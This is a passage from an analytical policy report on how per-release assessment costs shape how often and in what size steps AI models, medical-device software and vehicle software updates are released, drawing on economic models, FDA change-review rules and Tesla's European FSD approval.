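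Shops also make many tiny price changes, which a simple menu-cost model rules out. In US consumer price data for 1988 to 2004, Klenow and Kryvtsov (2008), in *State-Dependent or Time-Dependent Pricing*, found an average change of around 10%, but over 40% of changes (leaving out sales) were smaller than 5%. Midrigan (2011), in *Menu Costs, Multiproduct Firms, and Aggregate Fluctuations*, offered an explanation. A shop that has already paid to change one price can change others at little extra cost, so it makes small corrections along with a large one. Similarly, an AI developer could include the spreadsheet improvement in a release it is already paying to assess.

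Computer security has similar fixed costs. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers put off writing new attacks because developing one has a large initial cost. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams calculated how often organisations should install security patches. Military organisations, which are less sensitive to cost, tend to install network patches as soon as they arrive. Irregular patches to individual users' machines cost more, and both military and financial organisations do better to wait before installing them.

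Customers can batch releases too. *Security Patch Management* (Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, 2008) models patching as a game in which the vendor chooses when to release and the client chooses when to install. A business that installs new AI models only twice a year gets two large changes a year, even if the developer releases monthly.

### When fixed costs don't lead to batching

The result depends on *K* being the same for small and large changes. If assessment instead costs *c* dollars per unit of improvement, with no fixed part, the developer pays *cg* a month however often it releases, so it should ship every improvement as soon as it is ready.

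Assessment costs can also grow faster than the amount of change in a release. If changes can interact, as they may have in GPT-4o, the number of pairs to check grows roughly with the square of the number of changes. If these checks add *d*(*gT*)² to the cost of each release, the best interval shortens to √(2*K*/(*hg* + 2*dg*²)). In the starting case, if checking a month's changes for interactions costs another $2 million, the best interval falls from a month to about three weeks.

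An exemption for small changes may remove the reason to batch, depending on how the rule measures "small". If it compares each release only with the previous one, a developer can split a large improvement into pieces that each fall below the threshold and never pay for an assessment. The EU Code's lighter route largely prevents this because it counts gains cumulatively from the reference model.

A cumulative exemption like this still leaves some reason to batch, though much less. Suppose the developer can ship freely until its total gains since the last full assessment reach *a* months of progress. After that it must either pay *K* again or hold changes back. If *T*₀ is the best interval without the exemption, the interval between full assessments that minimises the monthly cost is √(*T*₀² + *a*²).

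In the starting case, with an allowance of one month's progress, the interval between full assessments is about 1.4 months. The developer ships small changes without a full assessment for the first month, holds changes for the next 0.4 months, and then assesses and releases them. Its largest jump is 0.4 units instead of one, and its monthly cost falls from $4 million to about $1.7 million. But up to a month's progress reaches the public without a full assessment. The calculation also assumes that checks on small changes are free, which they aren't under the Code.

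Rivals can make delay so expensive that the fixed cost hardly affects how often a developer releases. In the table, a tenfold rise in *h* cuts the interval between releases from a month to ten days. But the developer still pays *K* for each release, so its spending on assessment rises from $2 million to $6.3 million a month. This gives it more reason to make assessment cheaper by automating it or doing less of it.

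*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed budget between developing a product and looking for harms the product might cause. A regulator can step in only once the product is on the market. When firms compete in a winner-take-all market, each spends less on looking for harms than a monopolist would. Together, several firms may still discover more than a monopolist, particularly if luck largely decides who wins. A compulsory assessment before release would set a minimum for each firm's spending on finding harms, a benefit to weigh against any batching it causes.

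Competition can delay releases. If customers switch only to the best model available, a small improvement that leaves its developer in second place earns very little. The developer may wait until it has enough improvements to take the lead, even if assessment were free.

### Waiting time and overlapping reviews

Assessment also takes time. If each review takes *W* months, every improvement waits *W* months longer for release, which adds *hgW* to the monthly cost. That term doesn't depend on *T*, so the best interval stays the same. In the starting case, a one-month review (about as long as the EU Code's example of 20 business days) doubles the monthly cost from $4 million to $8 million, but the developer should still release every month. This holds only if reviews can overlap.

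If a single team does every review, one at a time, the developer can't release more often than once every *W* months. The developer in the table whose progress is ten times as fast would like to release every ten days, in steps of 3.2 units. With a one-month review and a single team, it has to release monthly, in steps of ten units. Three teams working in parallel would let it release about every ten days again, in steps of about 3.2 units.

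Waits can also grow long when a team keeps up on average but has little spare time. In a standard queueing model, changes arrive at random and one team reviews them, with every review taking the same amount of time. When the team is busy half the time, a change waits on average half the length of a review before its own review starts. When the team is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is four and a half reviews. Combining changes reduces the number of reviews and shortens the queue, so a developer short of evaluators has a reason to batch even if each review costs little.

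Hiring more evaluators doesn't help if one review needs the result of another. For instance, a developer that wants to use the EU Code's lighter route for a follow-up model may have to wait for the earlier model's full assessment to finish.

### Models of gradual adoption

So far *h* has stood for lost sales, but holding back a release can also delay what society learns about its risks, or give society more time to learn. A separate group of economic models covers how fast a society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. Their results differ mainly because of their assumptions about where the learning comes from and whether mistakes can be undone.

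*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models industries that can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be disastrous. After a disaster, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Society learns about the risk simply as time passes without a disaster. The best policy is to adopt gradually at first and faster later. With a 20% initial chance of disaster and half of the industries unable to switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years under this policy. If the technology improves faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years because there is more damage to avoid. Private firms ignore part of the damage, so they adopt too quickly.

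Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption so that harms show up only when people use the technology, and are more likely to show up with wider use. Suppose the possible harm is four times the benefit, and a second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If it can learn from use and reverse course, Gans's payoffs imply full adoption at once for any chance of harm up to about 39%. If adoption is irreversible, the best choice may be partial adoption or none.

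These assumptions affect how much harm batching does. If people learn about harms mainly through use, delaying a release also delays that information, and the loss to society exceeds the developer's lost sales. If the information would arrive with time even without use, perhaps because researchers can find the harms in a laboratory, waiting does less damage and may even help. AI seems to involve both kinds of learning. Evaluators can test before release whether a model helps with weapons, but OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery only once the public was using the updated model.

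In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both. They assume that scaling up a technology is irreversible and that the firm is more willing to gamble than society is. In their model, an "adaptive speed limit", a cap the regulator revises as information arrives, gives the best worst-case result when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants.

The name is slightly misleading about batching. The cap applies to the total level of the technology at each date, so a firm that has stayed well below it can jump straight to it. The modeled firm has no fixed cost per step, so it never waits merely to save on assessments. A developer that did have such a cost could take fairly large steps under this kind of limit.

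Other models examine how much to test a single product before release. In *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018), testing before approval costs money for as long as it lasts, while learning after approval is free but exposes people to any harm the product causes. The ideal regulator tests while confidence in the product lies between two limits, rejects the product if confidence falls to the lower limit, and approves it if confidence reaches the upper one. After approval, the regulator withdraws the product if enough bad news arrives. If confidence starts above the upper limit, the regulator approves the product without testing.

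For AI, this suggests that the right amount of testing depends on how uncertain people are about a change. A small change to a well-understood model would need little or no testing, so a large fixed cost for every release would be hard to justify. But the argument works only if developers can tell which changes are safe.

Withdrawal also has to be practical. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities that are costly to undo and whose effects become clear only after they begin. They ask when a regulator should commit to not reviewing an approved activity again. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, but nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

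*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models staged release more directly, though only for cybersecurity. In it, an AI company decides how long defenders get a new model before everyone else does. Defenders need the time because they have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Giving both sides the model at once doesn't help the defenders and may leave them worse off. To find the best head start, the company weighs the defenders' gain against what it loses by delaying the public release.

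The model covers the release of one generation and assumes that defenders can see exactly how far attackers have got. Panels of language models estimated how capable each side would be. The head start in the model resembles the period under the June 2026 US order when only trusted partners have a new AI model.

*Threshold-Safe Shock Absorption in a Compartmental Voter-Flow Model* (2026) includes a fixed cost for each additional stage, which these models of adoption and approval lack, although it concerns voters, not AI. Someone must release a fixed total load into a system that can safely absorb small amounts but not large ones, and that recovers fully between releases. If extra releases are free, the best plan is to split the load until every release is small enough to be safe. If each release has a fixed cost, the safe plan is cheapest only while that cost stays below a certain level. Above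 that level, making fewer releases and accepting some harm has a lower total cost, even though a safe plan is still available. This total includes all of the harm, so a developer that bears only part of it would give up the safe plan at a lower fixed cost.

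## Medical devices: how manufacturers respond when each change may need review

Medical device makers were deciding which changes needed a new review long before AI developers had to. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first published guidance on the question in 1997. Many medical devices are now AI software, and *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after sale, reports that more than 1,500 AI devices had US authorisation by June 2026.

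Some of these products are software as a medical device (SaMD), which is software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives the example of ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. In its maker's evaluation, it found 87% of the blockages (sensitivity) and correctly passed 89% of the scans without one (specificity). The maker might later want to retrain it on more scans. Depending on the device and the change, a manufacturer making such a change must send FDA a new submission, send a supplement to an earlier approval, or just record the decision in its own files.

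### Which changes need a new submission

The most common route to the US market is the 510(k), a submission showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. After FDA clears the device, the manufacturer judges for itself whether a change needs another 510(k). It does if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to the intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) breaks this test into questions:

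1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? If so, the manufacturer probably just needs to record it.
2. Does it only return the software to the specification that FDA last cleared? Again, a record is probably enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or call for a new safeguard against such harm? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).
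4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).

If the answer to every question is no, the manufacturer documents its reasoning, tests the change and ships it. If the tests produce unexpected results, the manufacturer goes through the questions again. FDA replaced the quality-management rules governing these records in February 2026, but its *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) now carries a note that the new requirements are substantially similar to the old ones.

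A fix that stopped ContaCT from crashing would probably end the assessment at the second question, with no new 510(k). Retraining that raised its sensitivity from 87% to 92% would very likely need one, because FDA counts significant improvements as well as significant declines. A manufacturer should expect to submit any change intended to reduce a known risk or significantly improve clinical outcomes, regardless of its answers to the other questions, so many of the changes that would help patients most carry the cost of review.

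Manufacturers can't avoid review by making many small changes. They have to compare each new version with the one in their most recent 510(k) submission, not with the last one they shipped, so small changes add up until together they require a new submission. The EU Code's lighter route for AI models counts gains in much the same way.

A manufacturer can put several significant changes into one 510(k), which is a reason to batch them. But if only one of a group of changes needs review, the manufacturer can ship the others immediately, as long as they work independently of that one. Separating changes this way is easier when the software consists of separate modules. It is less useful for a retrained neural network, where the same round of training may improve one result and worsen another.

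Higher-risk devices go through premarket approval (PMA), which requires more evidence. Changes that affect safety or effectiveness generally need a PMA supplement, and the manufacturer lists other changes in a periodic report. The type of supplement depends on the size of the change.

### Fees and waiting times

The fees below come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027.

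| Submission | Typical use | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Significant change to a 510(k) device | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| 30-day notice | Change to how a PMA device is made | $10,188 | $5,094 |
| Real-time supplement | Minor design or software change to a PMA device | $44,571 | $11,143 |
| 180-day supplement | Significant design or software change to a PMA device | $95,510 | $23,878 |
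| Panel-track supplement | Major change to a PMA device that needs substantial clinical data | $509,386 | $127,347 |

The 510(k) fee does not depend on the kind of change. PMA fees are higher for major changes, so a manufacturer saves less by combining a minor change with a major one than it would under a flat fee, and it has a reason to keep a change within the cheaper category.

For most companies, the fee is probably a small part of the per-release cost. FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) gives an average of 141 days to a decision on 510(k)s submitted in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). FDA's review took about 76 of those days, and the manufacturer had the submission for the rest. The average for radiology devices was 150 days. These averages will rise slightly because some submissions were still awaiting a decision when FDA compiled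 the figures in mid-2026. An analyst quoted by MedTech Dive (2026) put the average at roughly 156 days for the first half of 2026.

The wait is also hard to predict. A fifth of the decisions on fiscal 2025 submissions took 60 days or less, and a fifth took 237 days or more. Refusals are less of a worry, since almost 96% of the decisions were favourable. However, about 10% of the submissions that FDA accepted for review were withdrawn or deleted.

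If an improvement would earn its manufacturer $50,000 a month, waiting 141 days for clearance would cost about $230,000 in sales, eight times the fee. As in the order-quantity model, this wait doesn't encourage batching if reviews can overlap. But a manufacturer that wants to build a second change on the first probably has to wait for FDA to clear the first. If each change depends on the last, a company with average review times can get only two or three significant changes cleared a year, so it has good reason to put as much as it can into each.

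### Changes under EU rules

In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a single agency, assess all but the lowest-risk devices under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment. A significant change may require a new conformity assessment, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026).

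Manufacturers in the EU have less general guidance on which changes count as significant. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the main EU document on significant changes covers only devices that still rely on certificates from before the MDR. For other devices, the decision depends mostly on the manufacturer's quality system and its notified body. The AI Act's "substantial modification" has no exact equivalent in the MDR, so once the Act's high-risk rules apply to medical devices in August 2028, a company that retrains its software may have to classify the same change under two tests. The European Commission can narrow the overlap before then.

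Each notified body sets its own fees, so the EU has no single price to compare with FDA's $28,653. In December 2025, the Commission proposed clearer fee structures as part of a wider reform of the MDR. The proposal would also let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance, which US law already allows.

### How often manufacturers update their devices

There is little direct evidence of how manufacturers respond. Freyer and colleagues write that the paperwork and cost of reassessment often lead manufacturers to leave a device's AI model unchanged after the device goes on sale. This is informed opinion rather than a count, and the authors' affiliations include Philips, which makes medical devices. *AEGIS* also describes AI devices as generally "locked" after authorisation, but it doesn't measure how often manufacturers release new versions.

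Even if the claim is right, keeping a model static isn't batching, because the manufacturer drops improvements instead of saving them for a later release. Users never face a large update, but the software may become less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change.

A better test would follow individual devices over time. Researchers could count each device's submissions, measure the intervals between versions, and compare how often manufacturers make changes that need review with how often they make changes that don't. The supermarket study of price-tag laws made a similar comparison. This would be difficult for devices because companies keep the records of exempt changes in their own files, which FDA's investigators can see but outside researchers usually can't. FDA's published totals don't solve the problem. It received 3,966 510(k)s in fiscal 2025, but that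 figure combines new devices with changes to old ones.

Not every missing update is a loss, since review costs may also deter some changes made for commercial reasons. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have sometimes changed products to make comparison harder for competitors, extend a patent, or sell more of a supposedly improved version.

### One review for many planned changes

In 2019 FDA proposed a way to update AI devices without a new submission each time. It is called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer includes the plan in the submission for the device itself. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides it into three parts:

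- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will develop, test and introduce them. This covers managing data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and rolling out the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

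FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without further submissions, as long as it follows the protocol. Suppose ContaCT's maker expected to retrain it five times in ways that would each need a 510(k). Without a plan, it would either pay five fees, totalling about $143,000, and wait for five reviews, or combine changes into fewer submissions. With a plan, it could ship each retrained version once it had passed the agreed tests. Testing each version would still cost money, but batching changes would no longer save fees or reviews.

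One example is Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers updated it under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the original's sensitivity and specificity targets. The developers kept each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the update was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

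A plan can only cover changes the manufacturer foresees. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan doesn't give blanket permission for software that learns by itself, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. Drafting a plan also takes work upfront, which is wasted if the manufacturer never makes the changes. The later section on alternatives to per-release review discusses whether advance approval could work for general-purpose models.

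### Why few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that FDA authorised the first plan in the third quarter of 2023. The researchers found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans and a protocol for 83%. They called the low use a possible "missed opportunity". Because companies with differing levels of experience had obtained plans, they concluded that unidentified barriers remained.

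Timing is probably part of the explanation. FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version in December 2024. Reviews took almost five months on average, so most devices that FDA authorised before about May 2025 must have been submitted before the final guidance existed. That period covers more than two of the study's three years. The overall figure of 5.4% doesn't show whether use was rising by the end of the study period.

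Some manufacturers may have wanted a plan but found it too restrictive. Freyer and colleagues argue that makers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate the changes they will want, and that how flexible a plan can be depends on what the regulator will accept. A company that can foresee only one or two changes may find it easier to submit a 510(k) when it is ready to make them.

Few manufacturers may also have wanted to make frequent changes. Hospitals may prefer software that behaves the same way from month to month. Many bug fixes and security patches never needed a submission. A company that expects to sell the same model for several years gains nothing from a plan for retraining it. If this is the main reason, fixed review costs were not delaying a backlog of finished improvements, and removing those costs would not change the release cadence much.

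The last two explanations are hard to separate, because the old rules may have reduced manufacturers' interest in frequent changes. For years FDA approved only locked algorithms, so companies had little reason to collect the data or hire the staff needed for regular retraining. On balance, the low uptake is modest evidence against a large backlog of reviewable changes, at least for devices whose makers had time to use the final guidance. Counting how many of the 751 devices without a plan had later 510(k)s for changes that a plan could have covered would give better evidence.

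### When small changes add up to a worse device

Cheap, frequent updates also carry a risk. In drug research, researchers sometimes only have to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. If each treatment becomes the standard for the next, the small losses allowed each time can add up to a large one. Researchers call this "bio-creep", and Feng and colleagues used simulations to test whether it could happen to medical AI.

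In their set-up a manufacturer proposes a new model at each step, and an automatic procedure decides whether to approve it, using data collected from patients while the device is in use. A new model is acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity are each no more than 5 percentage points below those of the model it is compared with, and at least one of them is higher. Because the procedure has only a sample of patients to go on, it can make mistakes. They compared six policies:

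- Fixed keeps the original model for ever.
- Blind approves everything.
- Baseline compares each proposal with the original model only.
- Reset compares it with the model currently in use.
- BAC (for "bad approval count") compares it with every model approved so far, and limits the expected number of bad approvals over any period of 15 steps.
- BABR (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios") is similar, but allows more approvals after the device has clearly improved.

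The table gives average results over 50 runs for three of their scenarios. In the first, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures swapped places each time. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between worsening and improving every ten steps. In the third, the manufacturer honestly retrained the same kind of model on a growing set of data.

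| Policy | Gradual decline: final sensitivity | Rise and fall: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity | Growing data: updates approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 0 |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% | 38 |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 21.1 |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 3.5 |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 2.2 |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 2.5 |

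Reset allowed bio-creep in the first scenario. It approved about nine changes, and sensitivity dropped by more than 7 points, although no single acceptable change could lower it by more than 5. Baseline avoided this but did badly in the second scenario, where the original model was weak, so later models could lose much of what they had gained and still compare well with it. BAC and BABR avoided both problems because they also required a new model to compare well with the better earlier versions.

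Never updating was the worst policy in the second and third scenarios. When the manufacturer was honestly improving the device, approving everything gave the best results, and the stricter policies reduced average sensitivity by about 10 points because improvements arrived later. All the policies that allowed updates still finished with a sensitivity of 95% or 96%.

The third scenario also suggests a reason for batching that is unrelated to fees. Over 40 steps, Blind approved 38 updates and BAC only about two. Small improvements are hard to distinguish from chance with a limited number of patients, so a strict policy tends to approve an update only when the improvement is large. An approval system with no fees and instant answers could still lead to fewer, larger updates if it required statistical proof of each improvement.

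The simulations assume that patients and data sources stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the ranking of the models change over time, BAC approved models that looked good only briefly, and final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for the original model. The first scenario was also designed to cause problems, so it shows that bio-creep can happen but not how often. As a compromise, Feng and colleagues suggest that experts thoroughly review a device every couple of years while an automatic procedure approves changes in between.

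FDA's 510(k) rule combines features of Baseline and Reset. Between submissions, manufacturers compare every change with the same cleared version, which limits how far the device can move from it. When FDA clears a new version, that version becomes the point of comparison. Fibresolve's plan sets a firmer limit because every update must meet the original targets for overall accuracy.

### Recalls of AI devices

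The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices that FDA authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had 182 recalls between them. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, followed by delayed or lost functions. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures do not show whether large updates are less safe than small ones.

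The early recalls are consistent with large steps being risky, since a new product is the largest step. They could also have a simpler explanation, which is that any new product has faults and users find the obvious ones first. The share of recalls that came early is also inflated because many of the devices had been on the market for only a year or two, which left little time for late recalls.

More importantly, these figures don't link recalls to updates. To compare large updates with small ones, researchers would need to know how many of each manufacturers released, how much each one changed, how many patients it reached, and which recalls it caused. They would also have to account for recalls that lead to updates, since a company that recalls a device may have to change its software, and FDA may then require a new 510(k).

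Recalls are also a poor measure of slow decline. *AEGIS* notes that FDA's adverse event database can't capture gradual degradation, because such degradation isn't a reportable event. In the bio-creep simulation, a device lost 7 points of sensitivity over nine small updates. A device like that might never be recalled, while one that failed suddenly after a single large update probably would be. A simple comparison of recalls could therefore make small updates look safer than they are.

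## Vehicle software updates in Europe, China and the United States

The same companies sell similar cars in Europe, China and the United States under very different software rules, which allows a comparison that medical devices mostly don't. Carmakers send many changes as over-the-air (OTA) updates, which reach the vehicle remotely. European authorities approve a car before it can be sold, and a later software change can reopen that approval. China requires manufacturers to file every update and get a permit for some of them. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and the government checks afterwards.

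Suppose a carmaker has three changes ready: a video app for the dashboard screen, a retuned emergency brake, and a feature that steers through city traffic while the driver watches. The app can go out almost at once in Europe, China and the United States, but the rules for the brake and steering changes differ between them.

### What each update needs

Type approval is an authority's approval of a vehicle model or system before the manufacturer may sell it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the EU's type-approval standards incorporate by reference UN Regulation 156, which covers software updates. Under this regulation, an authority first audits how the manufacturer manages updates, including how it tests them and tracks which software each car runs. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then checks every update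 against the car's existing approvals. An update to a video app affects none of them, so the manufacturer records that finding and ships the update. An update that retunes the brakes may mean they no longer perform as approved, in which case the manufacturer has to ask for an extension of the approval or a new one.

The certificate costs the same whether a manufacturer ships five updates a year or fifty, so it gives no reason to batch updates. Extensions do, but only for changes that affect an approved system. A manufacturer with two improvements to the same brake would naturally submit them together. The certificate covers how a company handles updates, whereas a predetermined change control plan for a medical device covers a list of changes.

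In China, the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on 25 February 2025. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, another law firm's summary, sets out its four cases:

1. If an update leaves the car's main technical parameters alone, the manufacturer files it and goes ahead.
2. If it changes those parameters, the manufacturer needs a product change permit as well as the filing.
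3. If it concerns autonomous driving functions, the manufacturer needs a permit under the rules for admitting vehicles to the market.
4. If it fixes a defect, the manufacturer must follow the recall rules and immediately stop making and selling the defective cars.

The same notice added driver assistance, parking assistance and several other items to the list of main technical parameters, so more updates now fall under the second case. Fines are probably not the main worry, because under existing rules a manufacturer that fails to keep its filed information up to date and then ignores a correction order pays RMB 10,000 to 30,000, a few thousand dollars at most.

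The fourth case creates a safety problem because a company that admits to a defect must stop selling cars, while one that describes the fix as an improvement can continue. The regulator says it will inspect updates to catch manufacturers that hide defects this way. But the rule still makes safety fixes expensive, and companies already have little commercial reason to hurry them.

Manufacturers in the United States can ship all three changes without first getting a regulator's approval. Tesla can deploy updates there this way, whereas European rules require approval before a system goes on public roads (Electrek, 2026). If a US car has a safety defect, the manufacturer must recall it, and for software the remedy is often another update. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because its driving system could, among other faults, roll through stop signs. In December that year, it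 recalled about two million over weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla sent out software updates for both recalls, so owners didn't need to visit a garage.

The cost of a recall depends on what goes wrong, not on how many updates a company has shipped. The fixed cost of one more release is therefore close to zero, and a US manufacturer has no regulatory reason to hold finished changes back. However, drivers may find the faults first. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, points out that US federal authorities have two open investigations into Tesla's system, one into cars running red lights and the other into a failure to warn drivers.

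### Tesla's supervised driving system in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and overtake while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026 after testing it for more than a year and a half on a test track and on public roads. RDW's own work took over 3,000 hours and included more than 1,000 test runs, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) reported that the approved software was version 2026.3.6 and had to meet more than 400 requirements.

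Much of this effort went into getting an unusual system approved for the first time, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary update costs. The system didn't fit the existing rules, so Tesla had to use an exemption for new technology. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that an applicant must show the technology is at least as safe as the current requirements demand. One country can then give provisional approval, others can choose to recognise it, and the member states vote on whether to allow it throughout the EU. If they agree, the European Commission rewrites the rules to cover the technology, which takes about two years. Every manufacturer can then use it, so the first applicant pays for a review that partly benefits its rivals.

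RDW, the Dutch regulator, charged Tesla €365,000 for five months of work, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), which describes correspondence obtained by Reuters. European rules make carmakers cover the regulator's costs. At that rate, 18 months would come to about €1.3 million. After approving FSD, RDW counted nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system in the Netherlands, where a subscription cost €99 a month. If only one owner in ten subscribed, Tesla would earn about €396,000 a month, so a one-month delay in the Netherlands alone would cost it more than five months of review.

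Tesla still disputed the bill, calling the cost extremely high and saying it would withhold payment until it had an hour-by-hour account of the staff involved. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority could reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that RDW should accept Tesla's own test reports instead of sending an inspector to witness tests, and RDW offered to watch some of them remotely. When Tesla objected to a meeting about its over-the-air updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority didn't "question the quality and process for OTA's".

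These emails suggest that the cost of an assessment is partly negotiable, which the economic models leave out. A company that can negotiate a lighter assessment has less reason to batch its releases, but the public gets a less thorough review of each one. The emails don't show how much the concessions weakened this review. RDW says it did extensive testing of its own and independently checked Tesla's data.

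It is hard to measure how approval affects release cadence by comparing Tesla's European and US releases. RDW says that cars in the two regions run different software with different functions, and that the versions are not comparable one to one. European customers received no version of the system until April 2026, by which time US customers had received several generations. That gap shows delay but not batching, because Tesla had no approved European version to improve and so was not saving up improvements to spread the cost of a review.

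European drivers, though, made a large jump from ordinary driver assistance to a system that handles city streets, without the earlier, weaker versions in between. Tesla and the regulators did learn something beforehand. RDW's assessment used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe, and Traficom had let Tesla's own drivers test it in Finland for several years. This resembles an AI developer learning from its staff's use of a model before releasing it to the public.

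A useful comparison could count the software versions that reached customers in each region from April 2026 onward and record how much each one changed the car's driving. Counting version numbers alone wouldn't be enough, because a new version may change the driving model or only a menu.

### Later versions and the European vote

The approved software was already due to be replaced. The day before the Dutch decision, Elon Musk announced version 15, which he said used a model with ten times as many parameters.

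RDW dealt with a much easier change in November 2026, when it approved a set of adjustments Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The changes lowered the cap on how far drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10% and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) adds that the speed setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts. RDW judged that the changes would not harm the way the system drives, so the existing approval remained valid without amendment. RDW told the nine other countries that had by then accepted its approval, and Tesla could send the update over the air.

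So an update to an approved system didn't restart the 18 months. But lowering a speed cap only restricts what the car can do and is easy to describe and check. A driving model ten times as large would be much harder to fit under the old approval. Traficom notes that the current rules don't fully suit Tesla's software because it works as a single end-to-end system, not as separate functions. Retraining it to change lanes better may also alter its braking, so every retraining raises the question of whether it needs a new approval, as with medical AI and general-purpose models.

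The EU-wide vote has been delayed repeatedly. Tesla aimed for approval across the EU by summer 2026, and in June Traficom expected a vote in October. But Loupia's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (2026) reported that the committee's agenda for 6 October allotted 25 minutes to further discussion and included no vote. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) gave 15 December as the new date for the next meeting, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) says a vote is possible then but not certain.

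Twelve countries had recognised the Dutch approval by early December, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 countries with 65% of the EU's population. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months. The Commission has written that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary. While EU approval is pending, Tesla may prefer not to ship a very different version in Europe, because governments would have to judge a system that had changed during their review. An unfinished approval can therefore slow updates even if each update costs nothing to review.

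The wait has had some benefits. In June, Traficom worried that the speed setting would make deliberate speeding easy in a country where speeding is already common. Germany offered its support if Tesla renamed the system and limited the setting to 10%, and Tesla did both. Drivers must now also hold the wheel above 130 km/h. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reported that Finland recognised the approval on 10 November. Governments could probably have won these changes without delaying the whole system for months, but they would have had less bargaining power once it was on sale everywhere.

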